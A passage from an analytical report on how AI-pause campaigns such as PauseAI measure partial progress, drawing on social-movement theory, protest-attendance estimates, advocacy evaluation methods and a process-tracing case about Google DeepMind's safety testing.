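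Small wins are also harder to lose. Weick borrows a fable about someone who has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count whenever anybody interrupts. If she counts them in one run, she may have to recount as many as 999 sheets, but if she puts them in stacks of a hundred, she has to recount at most 99 loose sheets and the nine finished stacks. A change of government is an interruption of this kind, and a movement with several modest laws in place has less to rebuild afterwards than a movement that was halfway to passing a single large law.

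All this seems to conflict with MIRI's view that campaigners should state the full danger plainly. One of Weick's examples suggests a way to avoid the conflict. Alcoholics Anonymous openly wants its members to stay sober for life, but it asks them only to stay sober for the next 24 hours. A pause campaign could likewise be open about wanting a global halt while asking its volunteers to win one meeting or one amendment.

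Weick claims less for small wins than many people who cite him do. He says they don't form an orderly sequence towards a fixed goal, and usually share only a general direction. That may be enough for a cause such as cleaner water, in which every step does some good. A verified worldwide halt is more like his example of a large win, the Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution, where one missing piece meant the whole attempt failed and had to start again. His evidence comes from laboratory findings and anecdotes, including the record of the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team that won 59 of 60 games against weak opponents and only about half against strong ones. He does not compare movements that sought small wins with movements that didn't.

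Some grassroots organisers base practical advice on this idea. They argue that volunteers who see no results lose heart and leave, taking years of experience with them, whereas a group that has just won something finds it easier to recruit. A campaign with an end date, such as a ballot, also lets people rest afterwards. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed more than a hundred political scientists and sociologists, who ranked achievable demands second among the strategic and tactical factors it asked about. The ranking reflects expert opinion rather than measured effects on groups.

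The advice is also hard to follow, because nobody knows in advance which campaigns are winnable. One advocate of this approach cited two Denver ballot measures, one to ban slaughterhouses and one to ban the sale of fur, as examples of well-chosen goals, but voters rejected both in November 2024. A campaign can also aim too low, since people who joined because they fear extinction may not stay for a demand that seems trivial to them.

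### Measures worth having on their own

A liability law is a simple case of direct benefit. If a company has to pay for the damage its models cause, it has a reason to spend more on preventing fraud and cyberattacks, whether or not any government signs a treaty. The benefit doesn't extend to human extinction, the outcome the pause campaigns fear most, because nobody would be left to sue.

PauseAI UK is campaigning for a liability law, which it considers the most useful AI legislation that Britain could realistically pass soon. It has also proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, under which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would learn of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Neither measure would halt AI development, but the group says that measures like these make AI safer directly and can add to its own influence and credibility.

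Its example of the second is an open letter of August 2025, in which more than sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. The company had not given the Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing doesn't prove that the letter had any effect. But the politicians could make the accusation only because the company had made a written promise, so a voluntary commitment with no enforcement was still useful to campaigners.

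### Gorz's non-reformist reforms

The socialist writer André Gorz thought that whether small measures bring a movement closer to its goal depends on how they change the balance of power. Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, trace the idea to a book he published in France in 1964. Gorz disagreed with social democrats who believed that parliamentary deals could cure the harms of capitalism. He also disagreed with radicals who refused improvements that might make the system more bearable, a concern similar to Heyrick's and Francione's. He replied to the radicals that a movement that puts off all change until it is in power has no explanation of how it will gain power.

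In Gorz's terms, a reformist reform fits the existing order and leaves the people in charge at least as strong as before. A non-reformist reform shifts power towards those who want to change that order, which puts them in a better position for the next fight. His standard example is a measure that gives workers more control over production. How they win it matters too. Workers who get a pay rise through a hard strike learn that they can win, which they don't learn if an employer gives them the same rise without a fight.

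Whether a proposal is a step towards the goal can depend on how it is carried out. A plan to build 500,000 homes might take land from private owners and run the housing as a public service, or it might pay developers to do what they were already doing. Gorz wrote that reforms should be treated as phases in a struggle, "not as resting stages", and a movement that allies itself with moderates has to keep its larger aim in view. PauseAI UK relies partly on its name for this. It sees strong short-term incentives to water down its message and is glad that its name contains its main demand.

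Gorz wanted to end capitalism, a goal the pause campaigns need not share. The part of his idea that applies to AI is the question of who can do something after a measure passes that they couldn't do before. *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023), by the legal scholar Amna Akbar, examines how left-wing movements in the United States have adopted his idea as a way to build democratic power and not just to improve policy. Critical Resistance turned it into a chart for judging whether a proposal cuts police funding, challenges the belief that police make people safe, reduces the tools police have, and reduces the scale of policing. Body cameras fail all four tests because they cost money, give the police new surveillance equipment, and encourage the belief that policing is fine if officers do it properly.

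A checklist like this can be too rigid. In *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform*, the law professor Zohra Ahmed argues that a demand for openness may shift power or merely make minor improvements to the status quo, depending on the strategy around it. She helped to start a programme in New York that sent volunteers to watch criminal courts. Court officials got used to being watched, and the volunteers grew tired of watching when no campaign used what they saw, although the experience did politicise them. Published AI safety plans may well also achieve little unless somebody reads them and acts on them.

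*Reforming Abolition* argues that the line between reform and abolition is blurry, that most abolitionists want to reform something, and that they disagree mainly about what. This is a fair objection to using "non-reformist" as a sign of sincerity, but a weaker objection to the narrower practice of asking what a particular measure would change.

### Four questions to ask of a measure

Advocates can apply Gorz's idea to a bill by asking whether the bill adds enforcement capacity, whether it expires, whether it blocks stronger rules, and who can undo it.

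They give quite different answers for a state transparency duty like California's and for the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that six House members from both parties released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

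| Question | State transparency duty | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does it add enforcement capacity? | Some: a state office has to receive reports and follow them up | Yes: fines of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general can enforce the federal standards |
| Does it expire? | Not unless legislators write in an end date | The override of state laws ends after three years |
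| Does it block stronger rules? | No: the Illinois legislature has since gone further | Yes for state rules on developing models, no for state rules on using them |
| Who can undo it? | The state's legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Congress, which could also extend the override |

The questions are best applied to each clause separately, because an end date is a drawback in a duty on companies but an advantage in a block on state laws. The federal draft does better than the state duty on enforcement but much worse in that it would block state laws. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a ceiling.

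A state moratorium on large training runs would regulate development, so the draft would rule it out for three years. Under PauseAI's own theory of change, no single state can stop a global race, so losing that option would matter less than losing three years of precedents like the one in Illinois. Someone who expects superintelligence within that time should probably refuse the trade, but someone who expects it in twenty years might accept it if she trusts Congress to let the override lapse.

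State laws also affect what Congress must offer. Revanur thinks opponents of an override will negotiate only over a federal law stronger than the existing state laws. A later Senate proposal looks more like such an offer. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while again overriding state AI laws. The power to block a model is close to what a halt would require, unlike a reporting duty. Its value to a pause campaign would depend on whether it covered training and internal use or only public release. A campaign can use the four questions to identify what it would be trading, but not to determine how much lost state authority such a power is worth.

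### Asking for a pause that starts later

Incrementalists can also choose a demand that is itself partial. In 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI, a safety researcher argued that campaigners should ask for a conditional pause. Regulators would set a danger threshold in advance, and a developer whose model crossed it would have to stop making its models more capable until it could show that the risk would not arise. For example, the law might require a pause once a model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help. This resembles a company's scaling policy, except that regulators, rather than the company, decide when it must stop.

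The researcher gave several reasons for preferring a later pause to an immediate halt. A later pause gives safety researchers more powerful models to study, and it may last longer because political will should grow as the evidence of danger becomes clearer. Most people can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing. An immediate halt is easier to explain and harder to game, but the researcher thought these benefits were smaller. The researcher also opposed mass campaigning for a pause, arguing that companies under public pressure would do the safety work that looks good and neglect the work that matters.

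Safety then depends on the tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can also miss one if the testers used poor methods or didn't think of the danger. Suppose a test catches nine dangerous models in ten, and ten developers each train a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, which is far too high when a single failure could be fatal.

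Defenders of the proposal reply that regulators can leave a wide safety margin, for example by requiring a pause as soon as a model passes ten of the tasks. That would help, but each time regulators lower the trigger, more companies have to stop work already under way, and the proposal loses some of the support that made it attractive. If the trigger is low enough, the proposal becomes the immediate halt it was meant to replace. Conditional and unconditional pauses therefore differ mostly in where the trigger is set, which depends on how much a person trusts the tests.

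### Resting places and short timelines

Any step can turn out to be the last one. Gorz acknowledged that opponents could eventually whittle down any gain unless the movement followed it with new demands, but he thought "the risk must be run" because there was no other way forward. Revanur says that Encode is fighting the federal override because it doesn't want Congress to take the easy way out and copy California's law. That shows what the organisers intend, but not whether legislators and ordinary supporters will stay interested after a win.

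A harder problem with passing a sequence of small laws is how long it takes. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required third-party audits. About twenty months later, the Illinois legislature approved an audit requirement, which restored one provision of the bill in a different state. A movement that advances at this speed will not reach a global treaty within a few years.

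When her interviewer raised short timelines, Revanur answered that under this much uncertainty, "if you do everything, you will win". A small organisation can't do everything, though trying many measures makes sense when nobody can tell which will work. Ahmed, drawing on work with prison abolitionists, argues instead that Gorz's distinction is meant to force a movement to choose, because its time and energy are limited.

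Revanur's better answer is that politics moves unevenly. Governments respond to crises, and many advocates expect a "warning shot", perhaps a disruptive cyberattack, to suddenly make strong measures possible. Earlier laws would then matter because they leave trained officials and tested legal language ready to use. But she also observes that governments fixate on the kind of crisis they have just had. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, officials concentrated on cyberattacks, and few people took up cheap measures against engineered pandemics. A crisis might just as easily produce a strict cybersecurity law as a halt, so a pause campaign that is waiting for a crisis needs legislators to know its demand beforehand.

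## The view that success is an organised public ready to act

A crisis helps a movement only if the movement is able to use it. It has to get thousands of letters to legislators within days, fill a square, and brief journalists who have never thought about the subject. Some campaigners therefore judge the quiet years between crises by how many people they have organised and trained. By that standard, a failed bill that brought in a thousand committed volunteers may be worth more than a law that a few insiders negotiated.

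An organised public, like a legislative hearing, is valuable only for what it leads to. But a campaign can count its groups and volunteers long before it wins anything, so this capacity is easier to measure than progress towards a treaty.

### PauseAI's case for building a movement

PauseAI's fullest statement of this view is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 funding appeal by da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive. They describe their goal as preventing catastrophe. They demand a pause under a binding treaty, but call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and would back a better instrument if one appeared. They keep to a single demand because, they argue, people can't rally behind a hedged list of policies. In replies to readers, PauseAI added that its real product is a large body of people who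 understand the danger, and that these people would also help to win lesser measures, such as an international AI agency.

Da Rui and Fournes illustrate the problem with an imagined member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI convinces her in a briefing, but she does nothing, because acting would use up her political capital and no voter has asked her to. They say they saw this at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a real member, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

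The theory of change on PauseAI's website instead holds that the core problem is that politicians lack information and don't feel the danger. If that is right, a campaign should count the politicians it has briefed, but if politicians mainly lack an incentive to act, it should count the voters who will remember the issue at an election.

According to da Rui and Fournes, a treaty needs five conditions:

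1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political action.

They say PauseAI can help supply the first, third and fifth, and they leave the second and fourth mostly to experts and policy organisations.

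PauseAI's claim to the third condition is the most doubtful. It has groups in more than fifteen countries, but PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. One reader who admired the strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if it began with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia replied that smaller countries can offer Washington and Beijing a way out that neither would have to treat as surrender. That may be true, and it gives reason to hope for the third condition, but it doesn't show that PauseAI is supplying it.

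Governments also sometimes act without an organised public. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that no strong constituency lay behind the international moratorium on human cloning, but they argue that AI is different because companies and states have so much more to gain from continuing to develop it. Another reader pointed to a recent American ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, that no visible public campaign had asked for. PauseAI conceded that officials can act without public pressure, but replied that when one executive acts overnight, another can reverse the decision just as quickly, so a lasting pause would still need a constituency. This reply narrows the claim considerably, because it implies that the public might matter more for keeping a pause than for getting one.

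### Where the idea comes from

Bill Moyer, an American organiser, set out his Movement Action Plan most fully in *Doing Democracy* (2001). He divides the life of a successful movement into eight stages:

1. normal times, when few people notice the problem
2. proof that official institutions are failing to deal with it
3. ripening conditions
4. take-off, when a trigger event puts the problem in the news
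5. perception of failure
6. majority public opinion
7. success
8. continuing the struggle.

The fifth stage is the important one for measuring success. Activists expect a quick victory after take-off. When the crowds shrink and the policy stays the same, many decide they have lost, often just as most of the public is coming to agree with them. Moyer had seen this among opponents of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. In early 1978 they were despondent, although their occupation of the site the year before had inspired new groups across the country.

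Moyer's warning is useful to a campaign tempted to give up too early. But a failing movement also has shrinking crowds and an unchanged policy, so a campaign can't tell from its members' disappointment whether it is failing. It needs other evidence, such as a lasting change in the polls.

PauseAI makes more use of another part of Moyer's scheme, the four roles he thought a movement needs. Citizens make the concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue on to the agenda, and change agents organise the public. PauseAI describes itself as a change agent, although it also holds protests. Da Rui and Fournes call the four roles a practitioner's heuristic and not a law, and that description fits the eight stages too.

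In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a trigger event suddenly brings out far more people than the movement has ever had and it can briefly win things that had seemed impossible. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that the organisation has to exist before the event. The Englers also think that the terms of a settlement are a poor guide to what a campaign has achieved. Gandhi's campaign against the British salt tax ended in 1931 with a pact that conceded little on paper, but they regard it as a turning point, partly because the viceroy had to negotiate with him. A campaign can abuse this argument by claiming almost any outcome as a symbolic victory.

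In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), the sociologist Charles Tilly gave a more concrete list of what movements display to the people they want to influence: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober dress or the presence of clergy suggests worthiness, and matching banners suggest unity. A full street or a long petition shows numbers, and people who march in heavy rain show commitment. Da Rui and Fournes apply this to letters from constituents. They argue that a politician notices how many people wrote and how much trouble they took, but doesn't judge the prose.

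Hahrie Han, a political scientist, distinguishes mobilising people, which means getting as many as possible to do something once, from organising them, which means training them to take responsibility and recruit others so that the group can do more next year. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared local chapters of two American associations and found that the most active chapters did both. PauseAI's "recursive organising", in which each organiser trains the next, follows the organising approach. Han's evidence concerns what makes members active, so it doesn't show that active members get laws passed.

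### What PauseAI counts

Most of the achievements that da Rui and Fournes list are measures of capacity:

- more than fifteen national groups
- about two hundred applications to volunteer each month
- about eighty people from fifteen countries at a training conference in Brussels
- thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, from a campaign by twelve national groups around an AI summit in India
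- a London march of about 300 people, against a handful at the first protest in May 2023
- total spending of under $600,000 since 2023.

The French group is their best example of depth. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months.

These figures are a better guide to how many people are involved than to how committed they are. Applicants are not yet volunteers, and PauseAI's emailing tool lets a supporter write to a politician in under a minute. Until the first campaign with that tool, PauseAI could not track how many people took part. The low spending is impressive if the movement is effective, but it isn't evidence of effectiveness. PauseAI UK has given a more modest and more useful count of its own people. About twenty spend more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps a hundred turn up fairly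 reliably when asked.

Da Rui and Fournes also published a table of ways the movement could fail, with signs to watch for, which few campaigns do.

| Failure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People think PauseAI wants the West to stop while China wins | Others quote its material in support of the race | Ask only for an international treaty; build groups in Asia |
| People take it for an anti-technology movement | The press calls supporters Luddites, or supporters describe themselves in such terms | Keep to a positive message and stay apart from general anti-AI feeling |
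| Capture or drift | Local groups depart from the core values | A charter, a code of conduct, and power to withdraw the PauseAI name |
| Association with violence | A faction in or near the movement advocates or uses violence | Break with it publicly |
| Crowding out better work | Hard to observe; one proxy is whether its money comes from the same donors | Scale back, merge, or hand work to others |

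The London march of 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is for people inside a movement to interpret such signs. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's existing harms. Its narrow purpose was to get the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. But *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by a marcher who fears that AI could cause human extinction but otherwise likes it, describes most of the speeches as generic complaints about big technology companies.

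Da Rui and Fournes write that at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Another marcher disputed this, saying that each table simply listed its worries and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* also reports a closing summary that listed many concerns, with extinction first. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances. PauseAI sees this mix of concerns as a coalition coming together, though a sceptic could see it as drift.

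### How fast the protests are growing

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. The claim depends heavily on the February march, so it matters how many people came and whom they came with.

The best estimate of the march's peak size is about 300 people, and most of the counts roughly agree. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported an estimated peak of 300, and a total of 500 over the whole day according to Pull the Plug. The marcher who disliked the speeches also guessed 300, with an 80 percent chance that the number was between 200 and 500. The outliers are Evans (2026), who describes a group of 100 at the opening rally in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, and a participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), who remembers "thousands".

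PauseAI UK had also said that the two groups were there in equal numbers. A commenter on its funding appeal objected that only about 150 of the marchers should then count towards PauseAI's growth. Reading PauseAI UK's chart, the commenter put attendance at about 20 in November 2023. The doubling time is the number of months that passed divided by the number of doublings, and from November 2023 to February 2026 is 27 months:

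300 marchers: 27 ÷ log₂(300 ÷ 20) = 27 ÷ 3.91 = 6.9 months

150 marchers: 27 ÷ log₂(150 ÷ 20) = 27 ÷ 2.91 = 9.3 months

The commenter's correction lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about nine. The choice of starting date matters nearly as much, because the commenter puts attendance at about 20 again in May 2024, only 21 months before the march. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would leave PauseAI with 75 supporters.

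| People counted in February 2026 | Doubling time from November 2023 | Doubling time from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone) | 6.9 months | 5.4 months |
| 150 (half) | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 75 (a quarter) | 14.2 months | 11.0 months |

PauseAI UK accepted most of the criticism. It said it had not meant seven months as a precise figure, only to show that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. It thought 150 was somewhat too low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both. If the three-to-one guess is right, even the weaker claim is doubtful, because the commenter also put attendance at a PauseAI protest in June 2025 at about 75. However, Transformer's recollection is of only a few dozen people that summer, which would mean the protests had grown under any of these estimates.

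The reply also said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because the organiser had been busy, and that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. This makes attendance a poor measure of how worried the public is. It is a better measure of capacity, which PauseAI says it is building, but the trend will continue only if the organisers' effort keeps growing too.

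### From hundreds of marchers to a million

PauseAI UK has sketched a future in which its protests keep doubling until a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public. A million people then march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. The same commenter tried to estimate how likely this is. Doubling every seven months would produce a crowd of roughly 10,000 by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply it another hundredfold. The commenter gave the doubling a 50 percent chance of continuing, put the chance of a big enough disaster at 10 percent, and put the chance that the government would act on the protest at 10 percent:

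0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

PauseAI UK objected that the last two chances are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. It put the chance of a disaster at 30 percent and called the chance of government action after one "fairly high". If "fairly high" means 50 percent, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent, fifteen times the commenter's figure. Nobody has data for any of these inputs, so the gap between the two estimates mostly reflects how much two well-informed people disagree.

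The objection is sound, but it weakens PauseAI's claim to the credit. A disaster that would bring a million people on to the streets might also persuade a government to act without any protest, or the same crowd might turn out for a march organised by another group. The commenter asked how likely a protest of that size would be without PauseAI. The reply said that London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, but that many other things could explain this. It added that PauseAI would exist in some form even without new funding, so a donor should ask how much larger the funding would make the protests.

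In PauseAI UK's other scenario, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, rather than a million marchers, lobby on every AI question, as the American sugar industry does on sugar. The group gave itself about a 20 percent chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world, or about 50 percent if it had ten staff. Growing from its hundred or so reliable participants to 10,000 would take 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years if each took seven months.

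### What happened in September 2026

Campaigners in Britain seemed to have an opportunity that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future, while newspapers were reporting that AI agents had hacked companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Volunteers organised an emergency protest (Huck, *The people fighting back against an AI future*), and campaigners were outside Downing Street on 15 September. The deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to heed such warnings and was ready to work with international partners. More than seventy parliamentarians were also pressing the prime minister to support international safeguards (IBTimes UK, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent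 AI*, 2026).

This fits the theory fairly well. PauseAI did not cause the alarm, but it had a name people could find and volunteers who knew how to organise a protest. It is much harder to say whether that influenced the government, because ministers and parliamentarians had read the same news as everyone else.

Turning the surge into lasting capacity was harder. On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally, with around 1,000 people (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 5 percent of those who had signed up came. Even so, the rally was larger than the earlier trends predicted. A crowd of 300 that doubled every 6.9 months would have reached about 700 by then, and a crowd of 150 that doubled every 9.3 months would have reached about 290. The comparison is rough because Mills doesn't say where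 the rally took place. A jump after a shock also looks more like the Englers' whirlwind than steady exponential growth.

### Whether capacity leads to change

The history of earlier movements only partly supports this view. Gamson's results suggest that organisation helps movements succeed. But if Goldstone was right that crises matter instead, PauseAI is correct to expect an opportunity for change and wrong to think that its preparations will determine the outcome.

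Large numbers may not be necessary either. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* argues that small protests against genetically modified crops brought about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, and that AI protests are held back mainly by a lack of political allies. A campaign that accepted this argument might do better to spend its next hundred hours trying to win over ten legislators than organising a bigger march.

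PauseAI's table of failures omits the most awkward possibility, that the movement grows, stays peaceful and on message, and nothing changes. Organisers would be able to report higher membership every year, and the table would give them no reason to stop.

The promise that a crisis will open a window for action is also very hard to refute. If no crisis comes, the movement can say it is still preparing for one, and if governments do nothing in a crisis, it can say it was too small and needs more money. PauseAI could make the claim testable by writing down beforehand what would count as a window, what it would do in the first week, and what governments should then do differently. By the time of the funding appeal, it had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and it reported that many volunteers found the broadcast useful. Counting the news stories that mentioned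 a pause, or the legislators who changed their position, would be a harder test.

Da Rui and Fournes make one prediction with a deadline. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years. If PauseAI gets those resources, observers will be able to check the movement's size, but to judge whether it is effective they would need to agree on what it should have changed.

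## How campaigns and evaluators measure partial outcomes

Evaluators usually start by writing down, in order, what campaigners do, what other people are then supposed to do differently, and what is supposed to change in the world as a result. Schumaker's ladder covers only the government's part of this sequence and leaves out the campaign's own work. People tend to make a different mistake at each step.

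| Link | Example | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: what campaigners do | Staff ask legislators for meetings | Treating hard work as an achievement |
| Output: what the work directly produces | A hundred briefings take place | Taking volume for attention |
| Intermediate outcome: what other people do differently | A legislator signs a statement | Counting people who would have done it anyway, or treating a signature as a promise to vote |
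| Policy: a decision by a government or company | An amendment becomes law | Giving the credit to whichever campaign was most visible |
| Effect: what changes in the world | An operator shuts down a dangerous system | Assuming that the rule works as written |

For online campaigns, the number of people who send messages is a better guide to how many voters care than the number of messages sent. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that about 30,000 constituents used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages about superintelligence to American and British lawmakers, or roughly five each. An American who writes once to both senators and a representative has already sent three.

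The links are also harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. The British international development think tank ODI (2017) points out that the same event can be a tactic in one account and an intended outcome in another. For example, a debate in the House of Lords is an outcome for a campaign that wanted the subject discussed, but only a tactic for one that wants a ban.

### Why advocacy resists ordinary evaluation

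Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that evaluation methods that compare groups are almost useless for judging political campaigns. A clinic that vaccinates children can use such a method, by comparing their health with that of children elsewhere.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars, suffered a well-publicised defeat in the early 1990s, and won a major law in 2010. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law on greenhouse gases also had money, business allies and an agreed strategy, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Someone who studied only the health-care campaign would probably have recommended its tactics to other campaigns.

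Long gaps between results also make advocacy harder to evaluate. An evaluator in 1995 would have had good reason to write off US health reform, yet the Affordable Care Act passed in 2010. No single group could claim credit for the law because so many people had worked on it. Researchers at Dartmouth had studied how to contain costs, foundations had spent years bringing small businesses into talks, and organisers had built support for progressive politics in general.

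Tactics can also lose their effect as opponents adapt and other groups copy them. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. The same could happen to the emailing tools that pause campaigns now use, so the tools' early results may overstate what they will achieve later.

Reactive gains, in which a campaign prevents a loss, are hard to count, and ORS Impact's *When the Best Offense is a Good Defense* notes that evaluators have paid less attention to them. If Encode and its allies stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, those laws will not change. An evaluator would need evidence that the override was likely to pass without their campaign, such as a private count of votes.

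Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge whole organisations over many years and rely on people who know the politics well, much as governments rely on intelligence analysts. This is sensible for a funder with good analysts, but it gives outsiders little to check. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that competing organisations may judge each other too harshly and that friends may be too generous. Generosity between friends is a serious problem in AI safety, where many campaigners, funders and evaluators know one another.

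Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation disagree with them. In *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, they argue that advocacy can be measured with evidence that others can verify. Their foundation has each group it funds answer five questions in advance: who will change what, by how much, by when, and how will anyone know? One grant paid for a report on teacher quality. The foundation expected press coverage and then downloads, and it was pleased when the US education secretary cited the report. These results show that people noticed the report, but not that any school changed how it treats teachers. In Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles gives report downloads as an example of a "vanity metric". The foundation's five questions are still useful if a campaign asks them about later results, such as changes in schools.

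A reply to Teles and Schmitt in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* adds that evaluators can use methods other than randomised trials. Several of these are designed for cases where an experiment isn't possible.

### Methods for tracing influence

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for programmes without a control group. An evaluator sets out the theory of change, the assumption behind each step, and other possible explanations for the result. She gathers evidence and writes a first account of what the campaign contributed. She then collects more evidence on the weakest part of the account and revises it. She may be able to conclude that the campaign was one of the causes, though usually not how important it was. The conclusion is reliable only if she lists the alternative explanations honestly, because a campaign that considers only weak ones will always find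 that it contributed.

Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed outcome harvesting, in which evaluators collect changes that have already happened in what people or organisations do, then work backwards to ask whether the campaign helped cause them. For each change, they record who did what differently, when, and how the campaign contributed, in enough detail for an informed outsider to confirm or deny it. This is useful for finding results that nobody planned. But it can easily miss failures, because campaigners supply many of the examples and there is no change to record when a legislator ignores them.

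Process tracing examines a single case in detail and compares rival explanations of it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Ruled out |
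| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Only slightly less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

Suppose a detective suspects someone of a murder in London. Whether the suspect was in London that day is a hoop test, because the murderer must have been there, but so were millions of other people. Finding the suspect holding a smoking gun is nearly conclusive, though most murderers are never caught that way. Clear camera footage of the killing would be doubly decisive, because it would convict one person and clear everyone else. A motive is only weak evidence, known as a straw in the wind.

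### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's letter about Google DeepMind is a good case for process tracing because most of the dates are public. An evaluator would need to explain why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Gemini 3 Pro but not to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

- 25 March 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.
- 9 April: Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this appeared to break the company's promises.
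- 16 April: Google published a short document with a brief section on safety.
- 28 April: Google added detailed results and mentioned outside testers, but didn't name them.
- 29 August: PauseAI UK published the letter, with 63 signatures.
- September: Google updated its safety framework, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).
- November: Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

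The letter may have influenced Google, Google may already have planned to give AISI early access, or the company may have been responding to something else.

| Explanation | Evidence that would strongly support it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The letter influenced Google | An internal message, or a participant's account, that gives the letter as a reason | The order of events |
| Google had already planned the change | An agreement with AISI on Gemini 3 Pro from before 29 August | Other outside testers had early access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
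| Coincidence: other pressures or an industry trend | Similar changes at companies that the letter didn't criticise | AISI's wider record of testing, and press criticism since April |

The evidence for the last two explanations is suggestive. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that at least one outside tester had three to five weeks with a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview before deployment. Early outside testing was therefore not new to Google, though the testers are unnamed and may not have included the AI Security Institute (AISI). *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by AISI, reports that the institute has evaluated more than thirty models since November 2023. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had also seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).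 If AISI routinely tested earlier Gemini models before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and Google later went back to its usual practice.

The letter could have influenced Google only if the company decided on early access after 29 August. This is a hoop test, and nobody outside Google can apply it yet because only the release date is public.

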